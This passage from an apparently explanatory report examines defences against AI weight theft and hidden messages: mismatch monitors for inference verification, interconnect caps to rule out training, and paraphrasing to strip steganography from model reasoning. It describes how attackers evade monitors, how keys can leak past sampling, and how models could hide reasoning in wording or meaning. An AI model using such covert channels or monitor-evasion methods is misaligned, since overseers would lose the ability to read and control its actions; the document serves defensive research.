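The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who sends gibberish, which a simple filter would catch. A thief who already has to write plausible text sends much less than 16 bits per token, so verification slows that thief by a smaller factor. But the bound assumes that the accomplice has an exact copy of the model's probabilities and knows the seed, and that the attackers waste no capacity, so real thefts would probably be slower than the bound allows.

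A tighter bound applies if the accomplice does not know the seed and the attackers have little time to search for favourable responses. If 2 per cent of positions have two acceptable tokens, this bound is about 0.02 bits per token. Another bound applies if the server learns the random numbers for each token only after committing to the previous one. This bound should be even tighter, but the published formula gives about 0.86 bits per token for the same values, so the formula probably contains a mistake. Attackers might also increase the leak by choosing prompts that produce many near-ties, but it is unclear by how much.

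False alarms are a more immediate problem. The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate below 10⁻², while its introduction gives 10⁻² *per cent*, a hundred times lower. Even the lower rate would flag one honest token in 10,000. At two bytes per token, 1 TB is 500 billion tokens, so a company that checked all of them would flag 50 million honest tokens a day. Nobody could investigate each one, so the company has to combine evidence from many tokens. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to do this, because the best way depends on how the attackers spread out the theft.

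### Adding up evidence over many responses

A patient attacker leaves too little evidence in any one response to justify an alarm. Testing each day's traffic as a whole combines the evidence from many responses, but the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. If a daily test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 97 per cent.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a monitor that avoids this problem, so the company can look at the result after every response for as long as it likes. For each complete response, the monitor records only whether there is a mismatch at a position where the gap between the top two tokens was at least a certain size. Rounding rarely causes mismatches at such positions. Checking for any mismatch at all would be almost useless, because 41 to 87 per cent of honest responses in their tests contained at least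 one.

The company first estimates how often honest responses produce a yes, using responses from a server it trusts. To be safe, it uses an upper bound on this rate, *q*. The evidence *M* starts at 1, and after each response the monitor updates it:

new M = old M × (1 + λ(A − q)),

where *A* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The number λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts, and the monitor has to choose it before it sees the response.

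Suppose *q* is 0.1 and λ is 4. A yes multiplies the evidence by 4.6, and a no multiplies it by 0.6. For an honest server, the average factor is

0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1,

so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If an attack raises the share of yes answers to a half, the evidence typically grows by about two-thirds per response and reaches 200 after ten or eleven responses.

The alarm sounds when *M* reaches 1/α. A result called Ville's inequality applies to any quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and has no tendency to grow:

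probability that M ever reaches 1/α ≤ α.

A gambler who starts a fair game with one coin and cannot go into debt likewise has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200 coins, however long the game lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set α to 0.005, so the monitor raises an alarm when its evidence reaches 200. They allow another 0.005 for the chance that the company has underestimated the honest rate, which brings the total chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1 per cent. They run seven versions of the monitor with different minimum gaps and average their evidence, so they don't have to guess in advance which gap will reveal an attack.

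They tested the monitor on four models, at three leak rates for each. For each model, they used 250 honest responses to set up the monitor and another 250 prompts to test it. They drew repeatedly from the test responses to build 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each setting. The simpler attacker did not know the seed, so it could not tell where the near-ties were. The better-informed attacker knew the seed and caused mismatches only in near-ties, where honest servers also produce them. This made it harder to detect but limited how much it could send.

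| Model | Honest responses with a mismatch | Simpler attacker: median responses before the alarm | Better-informed attacker: streams caught at each leak rate, in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0% at 0.007; 46% at 0.018; 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0% at 0.010; 0% at 0.024; 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 6% at 0.010; 100% at 0.026; 100% at 0.047 |
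| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% at 0.007; 0% at 0.017; 0% at 0.030 |

The monitor caught the simpler attacker in every stream and never raised a false alarm. Whether it caught the better-informed attacker depended on how noisy the honest model was. It caught every leak of 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B but missed every leak of 0.030 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The two models on which this attacker was hardest to detect are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. A small rounding difference may change which parts a token goes through, and so have a larger effect on the scores. Four models are too few to confirm this explanation. If it is correct, defenders would face the same problem with most leading models, which use this design.

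For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built an alarm that goes off at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' rule classes as dangerous. It went off in at least 98 per cent of the honest streams and never detected the simpler attacker. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using their rule this way, but the result shows how badly a single-token alarm can work.

The monitor estimates the honest rates from only 125 responses, so its upper bound is 5.6 per cent even for an event that never occurred among them. A large company could use many thousands, which would lower the bound and might expose slower leaks. However, the test server handled one request at a time, so the results leave out the changing load that Thinking Machines identifies as the main source of mismatches. The 1,000 streams also reuse the same 250 responses, so they don't measure how well the monitor would work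 on a different service.

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed attacks. The limit on false alarms holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were when the company set up the monitor. If users start asking different kinds of questions, or engineers update the software, honest mismatches may become more common and the company may have to measure them again. The server must also have been free of attackers at the start, because otherwise the monitor treats their leak as normal noise.

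### Bulk theft and small secrets

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the leaks the monitor missed may be slow enough to delay the theft of a whole model, but that the monitor does not protect small secrets. By their figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a service that sends out 500 billion tokens a day would leak about 1.9 GB a day at 0.030 bits per token. If the monitor continued to miss the leak, stealing a 1 TB model would take about 17 months. But the 250 responses in a test stream contain about 70,000 tokens, which could carry some 2,100 bits at this rate, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. The monitor therefore fails the small message criterion for a key.

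A small secret can also give access to a large one. Rinberg and colleagues note that attackers might copy an encrypted backup of the weights from another system. They would then need to get only the 256-bit key out through the model's responses, instead of the 8 trillion bits the company expected the theft to require.

Checking only a random sample of responses creates a similar problem. If 1 per cent of responses contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, no matter how many responses the service sends. Sampling works well against someone stealing a whole model, who has to alter many responses. But a key can fit into a single response, and if the company checks one response in 10,000, it has a 99.99 per cent chance of not checking that one.

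To protect a key, the company would have to check every response before sending it. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option, in which the server writes a new response whenever one fails the check. This would take far more computing than checking only a sample, and users could no longer read a response as the model writes it unless the verifier kept pace. Even then, data could still leak slowly through the near-ties that occur without tampering.

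### Removing the honest mismatches

If honest servers never produced mismatches, a single mismatch would be enough to raise the alarm. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that mismatches from honest servers can be eliminated for much of the software in use. The rounding looks random from outside, but a verifier can reproduce it exactly given the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the server divides the work among chips, and the size of each batch. Most of these stay the same between requests. The batch size changes, but recording it takes only one extra number per step of the calculation.

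The verifier does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. In one test on part of a small model, all 71 million intermediate values matched. The program is slow, but a company that checks only a sample might need just tens to hundreds of processors.

Another approach is to make the order of additions independent of the batch size, so that the server's load no longer affects the result. Cankaya reports that Thinking Machines' early version reduced the server's throughput by about 20 per cent. DeepSeek has since built the approach into its V4 models and reports little loss of speed.

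Exact checking does not yet work everywhere. Some software for models with compressed weights adds numbers in the order that parts of the chip finish, and nobody can reproduce that order later. Cankaya's program covers only Nvidia chips and does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, although most of those tested gave identical results when rerun on the same set-up. The record of batch sizes must also come from a source the attackers do not control, because otherwise they could choose among several acceptable results by choosing what to report.

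An exact match proves only that the server ran the model correctly. Rinberg and colleagues exclude the case where the model itself leaks its weights as part of its normal behaviour. A model that had learned to hide messages in its text would pass the check, because the trusted copy would produce the same text.

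## Limits on traffic between AI chips to rule out training

A cap on traffic can block an activity as well as keep data from getting out. Suppose several countries agree to stop training large AI models but want to keep serving the ones they have (running them to answer users' requests). Both activities use the same chips, so an inspector cannot tell them apart by counting chips. But training a large model requires far more traffic between machines. A cap between the two levels would make training too slow to be worth attempting without affecting serving.

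Engineers call the connections between chips the interconnect, and a cap of this kind an interconnect limit. The inspector needs to know only how much data passes, so the company can keep its weights, training data and methods secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five include restrictions on the bandwidth or delay of chips' connections. (GPUs are the chips that most companies use to train and run AI models.)

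### Why training needs more traffic

To train a large model, a company divides thousands of chips into groups and gives each group a copy of the model and a different share of the training data. At every step, each group calculates a small adjustment to every parameter. The full set of adjustments, called a gradient, is about as large as the model. Before the next step, the groups exchange and average their gradients so that all the copies change in the same way.

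Serving a model doesn't require groups of chips to exchange data with each other, because each copy of the model responds to prompts independently. Chips within a group exchange a lot of data during both training and serving, so the cap applies only to traffic between groups.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradient takes up 1.34 TB. They assumed that a step takes ten seconds and that each group sends one gradient and receives another. For serving, they assumed a group of 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token:

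training: 2 × 1.34 TB / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

serving: 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

They rounded these figures to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, so training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic as serving.

Training also repeats the exchange many times. If training takes *n* exchanges of *S* bits and the cap is *R* bits per second, communication alone takes at least *n* × *S*/*R* seconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts *n* at about 235,000 for a model of this size. Over a typical home connection, which uploads about 7.5 MB per second, ordinary training would take 5,000 years. A thief could send the weights over the same connection in about two days, because they need to be sent only once. A cap can therefore rule out ordinary training even if it is far too loose to protect the weights.

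### A prototype with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two machines with two GPUs each. For training, they further trained two language models, the larger with 8 billion parameters, on new text. For serving, they ran a text model with 70 billion parameters, an image generator and a video generator. A small program on each machine recorded the traffic between them.

| Activity | Traffic between the machines |
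|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| Serving text | About 10 KB per second on average |
| Serving images | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| Serving video | Below 1 MB per second, with long gaps between bursts |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a threshold of 1 MB per second. In one version, the system raises an alert when traffic exceeds that rate or when more than 2 GB passes in an hour. In the other, the network caps traffic at 1 MB per second, which they report kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

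The image results show that serving something other than text can require less traffic than training, but the cap leaves little room. The image generator reached 70 per cent of the cap while handling one request every two seconds, so a busier service would need a higher cap or more groups of chips. Even text could exceed the cap, since 72 GPUs serving it at full speed would produce an estimated 1.4 MB of traffic per second. The proposed procedure lets a company negotiate a higher cap if it can show that it needs one.

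Real services may need much less than that estimate. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* calculates about 20 KB per second for a rack of roughly 100 chips by dividing the text that Google processes by the number of chips it owns. This is an average, but a cap has to allow for the busiest hours.

Before a machine can serve a model, the company has to load the weights onto it, and doing this at a practical speed exceeds the cap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated that loading the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would take about 75 days under the tighter cap they considered. They suggested a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, for example once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin instead propose sending the weights through a server that the inspector trusts, which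 checks the file before passing it on. Both methods create an exception to the cap, which the inspector has to monitor as closely as the cap itself.

### What the prototype does not secure

The monitoring software runs on the inspected company's own computers, so the company could make it report false figures. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore call their version "trivially spoofable" and present it as a way for companies to build confidence voluntarily, not as a safeguard against a government determined to cheat. The software also takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so it can miss short bursts of traffic. The hourly total is harder to evade, and a hard cap does not depend on the readings.

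The program monitors only the main network connection and the links inside each machine. A real data centre has other networks, and someone could add a hidden one. Scher and Thiergart would use special network equipment, with security cameras and physical inspections to show that nobody has tampered with it. They also suggest a metal cage like the one in Greenblatt's design, but around each group of about 128 chips instead of a whole building.

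A cap on traffic between groups of chips does not prevent a company from training a small model inside one group. It also covers only chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to become the main problem if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, because small sites are hard to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested only four GPUs and did not measure a working data centre. In a data centre, researchers use many chips for experiments that resemble neither a full training run nor ordinary serving, and some customers use the same chips for other purposes, such as simulating the weather. Nobody yet knows how often a cap would interfere with this work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left that question, and tests on larger and newer machines, to later projects.

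### Training with less communication

Developers have commercial reasons to reduce the traffic that training requires. They may not be able to get enough electricity for a huge data centre in one place, and low-communication methods let them spread a training run over several sites. Google DeepMind's method is one of the most advanced. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that it reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84 in a simulation with eight data centres. In real training runs, models trained this way scored 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 per cent for ordinary training. Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

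Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested an earlier method of this kind on their 8-billion-parameter model. It cut the total traffic between the two machines from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The alert still caught the run, because the remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, far above anything they had seen from serving.

They do not report trying this method under the hard cap, but the totals allow a rough estimate. At 1 MB per second, the original run's 10 TB would take about 116 days to send, and the low-communication run's 100 GB would take about 28 hours. At the measured rate of about 2 GB per second, the original run would have needed less than an hour and a half. The cap would therefore slow ordinary training about 2,000-fold. Low-communication training sends a hundredth as much data, so the cap would slow it only about twentyfold, which is still a serious obstacle.

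The alert's success is weaker evidence than the cap's effect. The alert worked because the traffic looked different from serving traffic, and a developer hiding a training run would try to make the two look alike. A hard cap limits total traffic regardless of what it looks like.

### How much room is left for a cap

Scher and Thiergart accounted for low-communication training in their proposal from the start. For Llama 3.1, they calculated that ordinary training needs 131 GB per second in each direction, while serving needs only 85 KB per second, a ratio of 1.5 million. They assumed that better methods could cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 MB per second, which would reduce the ratio to about 150. This assumption is rough because it multiplies the savings from separate experiments, one of which did not involve training a model from scratch.

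They suggested a cap of 125 KB per second to make training about 100 times slower. A training run that normally takes three months would then take about 26 years. Under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap of 1 MB per second, the same run would take a little over three years, which a patient government might accept. But the tighter cap is less than a tenth of the 1.4 MB per second that the 2026 estimate gives for serving at full speed. The two serving estimates differ partly because of the choice of model and hardware, but the difference shows that the level a cap must permit can also change.

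Compressing the text would let serving fit under a much lower cap, as it does with upload limits. Scher and Thiergart allowed 17 bits per token and noted that compression could probably bring this below one bit.

They also considered splitting the model by layers during training, so that each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes intermediate results to the next group. This requires at least 1,000 times as much traffic as serving, a much narrower gap than for ordinary training. They estimated that under a cap of 125 KB per second, such a run would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's original training, even if compression reduced the traffic a hundredfold.

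Low-communication training uses computing power less efficiently. Epoch AI cites experiments in which dividing the work among eight groups instead of one had the same effect as cutting total computing power by a factor of 1.5, and the loss grows with the number of groups. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modelled training over the internet and found that it becomes much more expensive as bandwidth falls, but judged that governments could not realistically cap ordinary internet connections. A cap inside a data centre that inspectors can visit is easier to enforce.

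At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the leading models. But their computing power had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. Epoch AI expected that bandwidth would not be the main obstacle for long, but doubted that such projects could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A country that already owns the chips would not have that problem.

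### A threshold that depends on present algorithms

The traffic needed to train a good model depends on the best method anyone has found so far, so it isn't fixed like the length of an encryption key. Each improvement reduces the traffic needed, much as better compression reduces the number of bits that a thief has to send to steal a model's weights. Methods are still improving. In small simulations, *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) found that updates may need only one to five bits per value, compared with the 16 that ordinary training commonly uses.

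Scher and Thiergart thought improvements were unlikely to close the gap between training and serving completely, though they accepted that the cap might have to change over time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* finds no reason why training must always involve more communication than serving. The batch of training data used to calculate a gradient can be about a million times smaller than the gradient itself, so in theory the gradient could be compressed to the size of the batch or less. Nobody can do this today, but no proven lower limit rules it out.

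Some kinds of training already need little traffic between chips. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the more successful ones. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts, which is the same operation as serving users. The forum post concludes that limits on communication might hardly slow this kind of training unless inspectors add stricter checks, such as rerunning outputs with a very small error tolerance. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also leave open whether their cap would prevent it. The clearest evidence for interconnect limits therefore covers the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, but not everything that makes a model more capable.

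In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, partly according to the speed of their connections. It dropped this bandwidth threshold a year later, and the announcement by BIS, the export-control agency, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, lists "recent technological developments" among the reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a warning from Ramiah and colleagues that the value of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth of the bandwidth.

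A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), treats chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Google DeepMind's run across four regions used connections well below 25 gigabits per second, so the speed test alone could have missed it, but the test of working together would still apply. To apply that test, however, inspectors must find out what the chips are doing, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

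An agreement that relies on a cap needs a way to lower it as training methods improve. With Scher and Thiergart's network equipment, inspectors can do this fairly easily because they don't have to replace the chips, but a country that leaves the agreement can also easily remove the cap. Inspectors can lower the cap only until it starts to interfere with serving. If training ever needs no more traffic than serving does, a cap won't be able to rule out training without also interfering with serving.

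## Paraphrasing model text to remove hidden messages

Rerunning a model can show that a server sent the text the model wrote, but this check would not catch a message that the model itself had hidden in the text. One remedy is to have a trusted model paraphrase the text, keeping the meaning but not the original wording, before the first model continues from it or another program acts on it. This paraphrase defence leaves the channel open because the meaning still has to get through, so its value depends on how much hidden information survives paraphrasing.

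### Text with a second reader

Developers read a model's written reasoning to learn what it is doing, which works only if the text means the same to the model as to the reader. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, studied one way this could fail. If a model learned to choose among equally good phrasings according to an intermediate result, it could later recover that result from its own text. The model would then be both sender and receiver on a covert channel. Two models that exchange messages could use the same kind of code.

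A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each token. To work through a longer chain of steps, it has to write some of them down, and a reader can normally follow them. A model that could hide these steps in text that appeared to be about something harmless could plan over thousands of tokens without the reader noticing.

Training might accidentally encourage a model to disguise its reasoning. Developers reward correct answers, and they may also penalise reasoning that is too long or that users dislike. A model that kept the useful steps but disguised them would earn the reward and avoid the penalty. Anthropic therefore tries to keep its training rewards from depending on the reasoning text. When it trained Claude Opus 4.6, a technical error let the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01 per cent of training episodes.

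Roger and Greenblatt showed that a model can be taught a simple code. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo political questions with a short biography of the user, and the model needed several steps to work out the user's politics from the biography. A version trained to answer immediately agreed with the user 54 per cent of the time. They trained another version to begin with one of 18 bland opening sentences, each standing for a different intermediate result, a choice that carries just over four bits. This version agreed with the user 80 per cent of the time, although nothing in its answers looked like reasoning about the user. Choosing the opening at random did not help, so the improvement came from the code and not from the extra words.

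Even with this teaching, two of the six training runs failed to learn the code properly. *NEST* (February 2026) found that leading models could do only the simplest hidden reasoning, in toy tasks such as counting. It concluded that developers did not yet need to monitor for it, but the models were already improving.

Newer models are harder to judge. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes their reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Its September *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, but neither finding is evidence of a hidden message.

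### Why the paraphraser has to be weaker

The paraphraser rewords the writer's text before the reader sees it. To apply it to a model's own reasoning, the developer pauses the model at intervals, rewords what it has written so far, and lets it continue from the new version without access to the original.

The paraphraser must not recognise a hidden message and carry it over into the new text, so Roger and Greenblatt wanted a model too weak to decode one. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword answers from the stronger GPT-4. A weak paraphraser may also spoil a good answer, but on 254 mathematics questions the reworded answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also did better than reasoning that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote to fit GPT-4's final answers, so the paraphrases preserved some of what made GPT-4's own reasoning useful.

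The results were worse on 256 more varied requests, where rewording lowered the scores of both models' answers by 8 per cent. Roger and Greenblatt expected the loss to be negligible for many tasks in programming, planning and law, but not for poetry or other work that depends on exact wording. At October 2023 prices, the second model added about 5 per cent to the cost of an answer. It added about 50 per cent to the waiting time, because it was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

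The defence also requires a trusted model that is not much less capable than the model whose text it paraphrases. If no trusted model can follow a future model's reasoning, the developer will have to choose between damaging that reasoning and using an untrusted paraphraser that might preserve the hidden messages.

### Three bits per kilobyte

To estimate how much could survive paraphrasing, Roger and Greenblatt did not wait for models to develop codes of their own. They built six schemes for hiding messages, using ordinary programs that could call on language models, and tried to make them at least as good as anything a model might learn. Each trial had four steps:

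1. The encoder answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded the answer.
3. The decoder tried to recover the string from the new version.
4. A judge model scored the answer before and after rewording, because training would discourage a code that made answers worse.

Before paraphrasing, some schemes hid several bits in each answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them hid fewer than two bits per answer. The answers averaged roughly 750 to 1,300 bytes, and Roger and Greenblatt reported the result as at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

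This is about a 200-fold reduction from the entropy of the model's answers, the average uncertainty about which text it will write. A sender can hide no more than this entropy without changing how often the model gives each answer. Roger and Greenblatt measured 783 bits of entropy in an average answer of 1,274 bytes from one of the models they used, or about 600 bits per kilobyte. The reduction is 2,700-fold if measured from the roughly 8,000 bits that a kilobyte contains, but that comparison is less fair because a sender who used all of them would produce gibberish.

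| | Bits per kilobyte | Bits in 100 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| Most that could be hidden without changing the model's usual range of answers | about 600 | about 60,000 |
| Roger and Greenblatt's limit after paraphrasing | about 3 | about 300 |

A limit per kilobyte caps the rate at which information can leak, measured by length of text instead of time. At 3 bits per kilobyte, 100 kilobytes of reasoning, or about 17,000 words, could still carry some 300 bits, more than a 256-bit encryption key. To cap the total, the developer would also have to limit how much the model can write. A limit of 10 kilobytes would allow 30 bits, but the count would start again if the model could save notes and continue in a new session.

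Roger and Greenblatt concluded that a capacity of 3 bits per kilobyte of text would make encoded reasoning "mostly useless". This is plausible for elaborate plans, since a hidden note of 100 characters takes up 800 bits without compression and would need about 270 kilobytes of text. It is less convincing for short messages. The code in their own demonstration carried just over four bits, which would fit into about 1.4 kilobytes, and a yes-or-no answer would fit into a third of a kilobyte.

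The average also doesn't show how unevenly the bits arrive. Some of the schemes used 30-bit messages, and Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from how often the whole message survived. By their formula, an average of two bits per answer means that about one answer in twelve delivers all 30 bits and the rest deliver nothing, so a sender who needs to succeed only once can keep trying.

They explained why some of these longer messages survive. Suppose the decoder recognises a hidden message of *n* bits with probability *q*, the paraphraser is equally good at spotting it, and their successes are unrelated. The message gets through when the decoder spots it and the paraphraser does not, so the average leak is about

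n × q × (1 − q) bits.

With a 30-bit message and a paraphraser that catches nine in ten, an average of 2.7 bits per answer still get through. Roger and Greenblatt added a check that penalised suspicious-looking answers and ruled out the most blatant schemes. A scheme that avoided the penalty still carried two bits per answer with only a small loss of quality.

The figure of 3 bits was measured on six schemes from 2023 that Roger and Greenblatt called quite simple. For inference verification, Rinberg and colleagues could limit every possible attack by counting the responses that would pass, but nobody has made a similar count for paraphrasing. Current models may be less dangerous than the tested schemes, whose encoders and decoders shared secrets that a model would have to invent for itself, but a model that learns a better code through long training may be more dangerous. Roger and Greenblatt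 also expected code and scientific papers to be harder to paraphrase than the general requests and mathematics they tested.

### Watermarks and unaltered text

Watermark designers, by contrast, want a hidden pattern in model text to survive when someone edits the text or copies part of it, so that a company can recognise what its model wrote. Roger and Greenblatt note that most watermarks reliably carry one bit per block of text, which indicates whether a model wrote it. A few carry several bits to identify the user who requested the text.

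Watermarks carry little information because they repeat the same signal across many tokens. A common kind makes some tokens slightly more likely, and a detector counts how many of these favoured tokens appear. Each one is only weak evidence of a watermark, but the evidence becomes strong over a long passage that contains more of them than chance would explain.

If the text reaches the reader unaltered, the sender doesn't need this repetition, and the length of the hidden message can in principle approach the entropy of the text. That is about 600 bits per kilobyte in the example above, compared with one bit per block when the sender repeats it. Even an imperfect paraphraser therefore helps the defender, because a sender who expects changes has to use most of the channel's capacity for repetition.

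Paraphrasing could let through more hidden information than a robust watermark carries in the same amount of text, because a watermark has to meet stricter requirements. It has to work on any text, and its detector must take little compute and almost never raise a false alarm. Someone hiding a message can wait for a suitable text and may accept that the message arrives only occasionally.

### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

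If a model depends on a code in its reasoning, rewording that reasoning should make the model worse at its task. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, tested this at Anthropic with an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword 10,000 pieces of the model's reasoning that had led to correct answers on mathematics problems. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model to imitate the original reasoning and another to imitate the reworded reasoning. The base model had not yet gone through the training that might have produced a code.

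The two copies scored almost the same on new mathematics problems. Copies trained with no reasoning, or with counting to 3,000 in its place, did badly. The model therefore needed the content of the reasoning, not just more tokens for calculation, but did not seem to need the original wording.

Paraphrasing can destroy a code, such as one hidden in list formatting, by giving every list the same format or by choosing formats at random. Either way, the new format carries no information about the original choice. But if the paraphraser consistently swaps one format for another, the code survives in a new form, and a model trained on the paraphrased text could learn the new code. To make this less likely, Roger told the paraphraser to follow standard formatting rules and left some randomness in its choices.

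In a reply under the post, a commenter who appears to be Roger estimates how much a surviving code could matter. The commenter assumes that the rewording broke at least a fifth of any code, so a code could account for at most five times the difference between the two copies. That limit is about 7 percentage points, compared with more than 50 points for writing out the reasoning at all. The commenter would find a difference of about 5 points between the copies very concerning. The estimate is rough, because losing a fifth of a code need not remove a fifth of its benefit.

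A more direct test would reword the reasoning while the model is still working, as the paraphrase defence does. Roger made an exploratory attempt, but the results were hard to interpret. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy by 7 per cent. This is also a practical problem for the defence, since a model may do worse just because the text looks unfamiliar. Training the model to work with a paraphraser might prevent this loss of accuracy.

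In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the main test for Claude Opus 4.6, using 11,000 mathematics transcripts and a newer paraphraser that copied fewer long passages. The two copies again had very similar scores, this time on problems from a mathematics competition. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses from its reasoning on mathematics tasks.

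This is good evidence about mathematics, but it doesn't show a limit on what a model could send, because a message unrelated to the mathematics would not affect the score, whether or not it survived the rewording. Roger's model also had plenty of room to write out its reasoning, so a more compact code would have helped it little. The results may differ for models that developers train to be brief.

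Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that either result of the test is ambiguous. Equal scores may mean there was no code, or that the code survived and the second copy learned it too. A lower score may mean the model lost a useful code, or that the paraphraser damaged the reasoning. The researchers planted six codes in model text, and paraphrasing instructions adapted from Roger's failed to remove five of them. Harsher instructions removed more but damaged the content of 16 per cent of the texts.

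Anwar and colleagues accept that codes that arise during training may be less sharply defined than planted ones and easier to disrupt. Their experiments therefore show that paraphrasing can fail, but they don't show that it failed in Anthropic's tests.

### Messages carried by meaning

Paraphrasing is meant to remove messages hidden in a text's wording while keeping its meaning, but a model can also hide messages in the meaning, through its choice of what to say. If it could reasonably give any of eight answers to a question, its choice can carry three bits. A paraphraser can remove those bits only by changing the answer, which it is supposed to preserve. Better paraphrasing cannot solve this problem, because even a perfect paraphrase would preserve the whole message. Anwar and colleagues found that neither of the two paraphrasers they tested removed messages carried by meaning.

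A defender can still reduce the number of choices. One of Roger and Greenblatt's paraphrasers kept only the information relevant to the user's question, so a message hidden in an irrelevant detail would disappear. They also suggested penalising unusual choices, for example by requiring the standard illustration of an idea or a common programming style. This matters most where the paraphraser can't make the choice itself. In code, swapping two steps may make no difference or may break the program, and a weak model often can't tell which.

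These measures narrow the channel further, but they close it only if a task has just one acceptable answer and one acceptable way to explain it. A routine calculation may come close to meeting that condition, but a research plan can have many acceptable versions, and forcing every plan into a standard form would remove much of the reason for using a capable model.

Summarising goes further than paraphrasing because it deliberately discards some of the meaning. Anthropic already summarises some of the text that Claude Fable 5 writes between its actions, though the aim is to stop competitors from training models on it. According to ai.rud.is, a smaller model rewrites passages of 50 to 500 tokens as shorter paraphrases. When Anthropic tested the defence by training other models on the resulting transcripts, the benefit of this training fell clearly for coding and cybersecurity tasks, but the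 results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described its defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

Losing information is acceptable here because Anthropic doesn't want competitors to have it. But someone checking a model's reasoning for signs of a problem needs the details that a summary may leave out. Paraphrasing also can't recover details that the model left out of its reasoning.

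### Measuring usefulness instead of bits

Anthropic judged its summaries by how much they helped another model, without counting the hidden bits that remained. Anwar and colleagues propose a similar measure for hidden messages in general. This measure, the steganographic gap, is how much more a text helps a reader who can decode its hidden message than one who cannot.

The reader who may know the code is the receiver. The other reader, the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it. An auditor gives both of them a task and compares their best scores with and without the text:

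benefit to a reader = best score with the text − best score without it

steganographic gap = benefit to the receiver − benefit to the sentinel.

The gap has the same units as the score, such as percentage points of accuracy. To compare different tasks, the auditor can divide the gap by the receiver's benefit. This normalised gap is the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel does not get. It is zero if both readers benefit equally and one if only the receiver benefits.

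In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track a coin through a series of flips, using code words for heads and tails. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 points. A version that had not learned the code gained only about 4 points, leaving a gap of about 48 points, or 0.92 when normalised. A third version, which had learned half of the code words, gained 37 points, reducing the normalised gap to 0.29.

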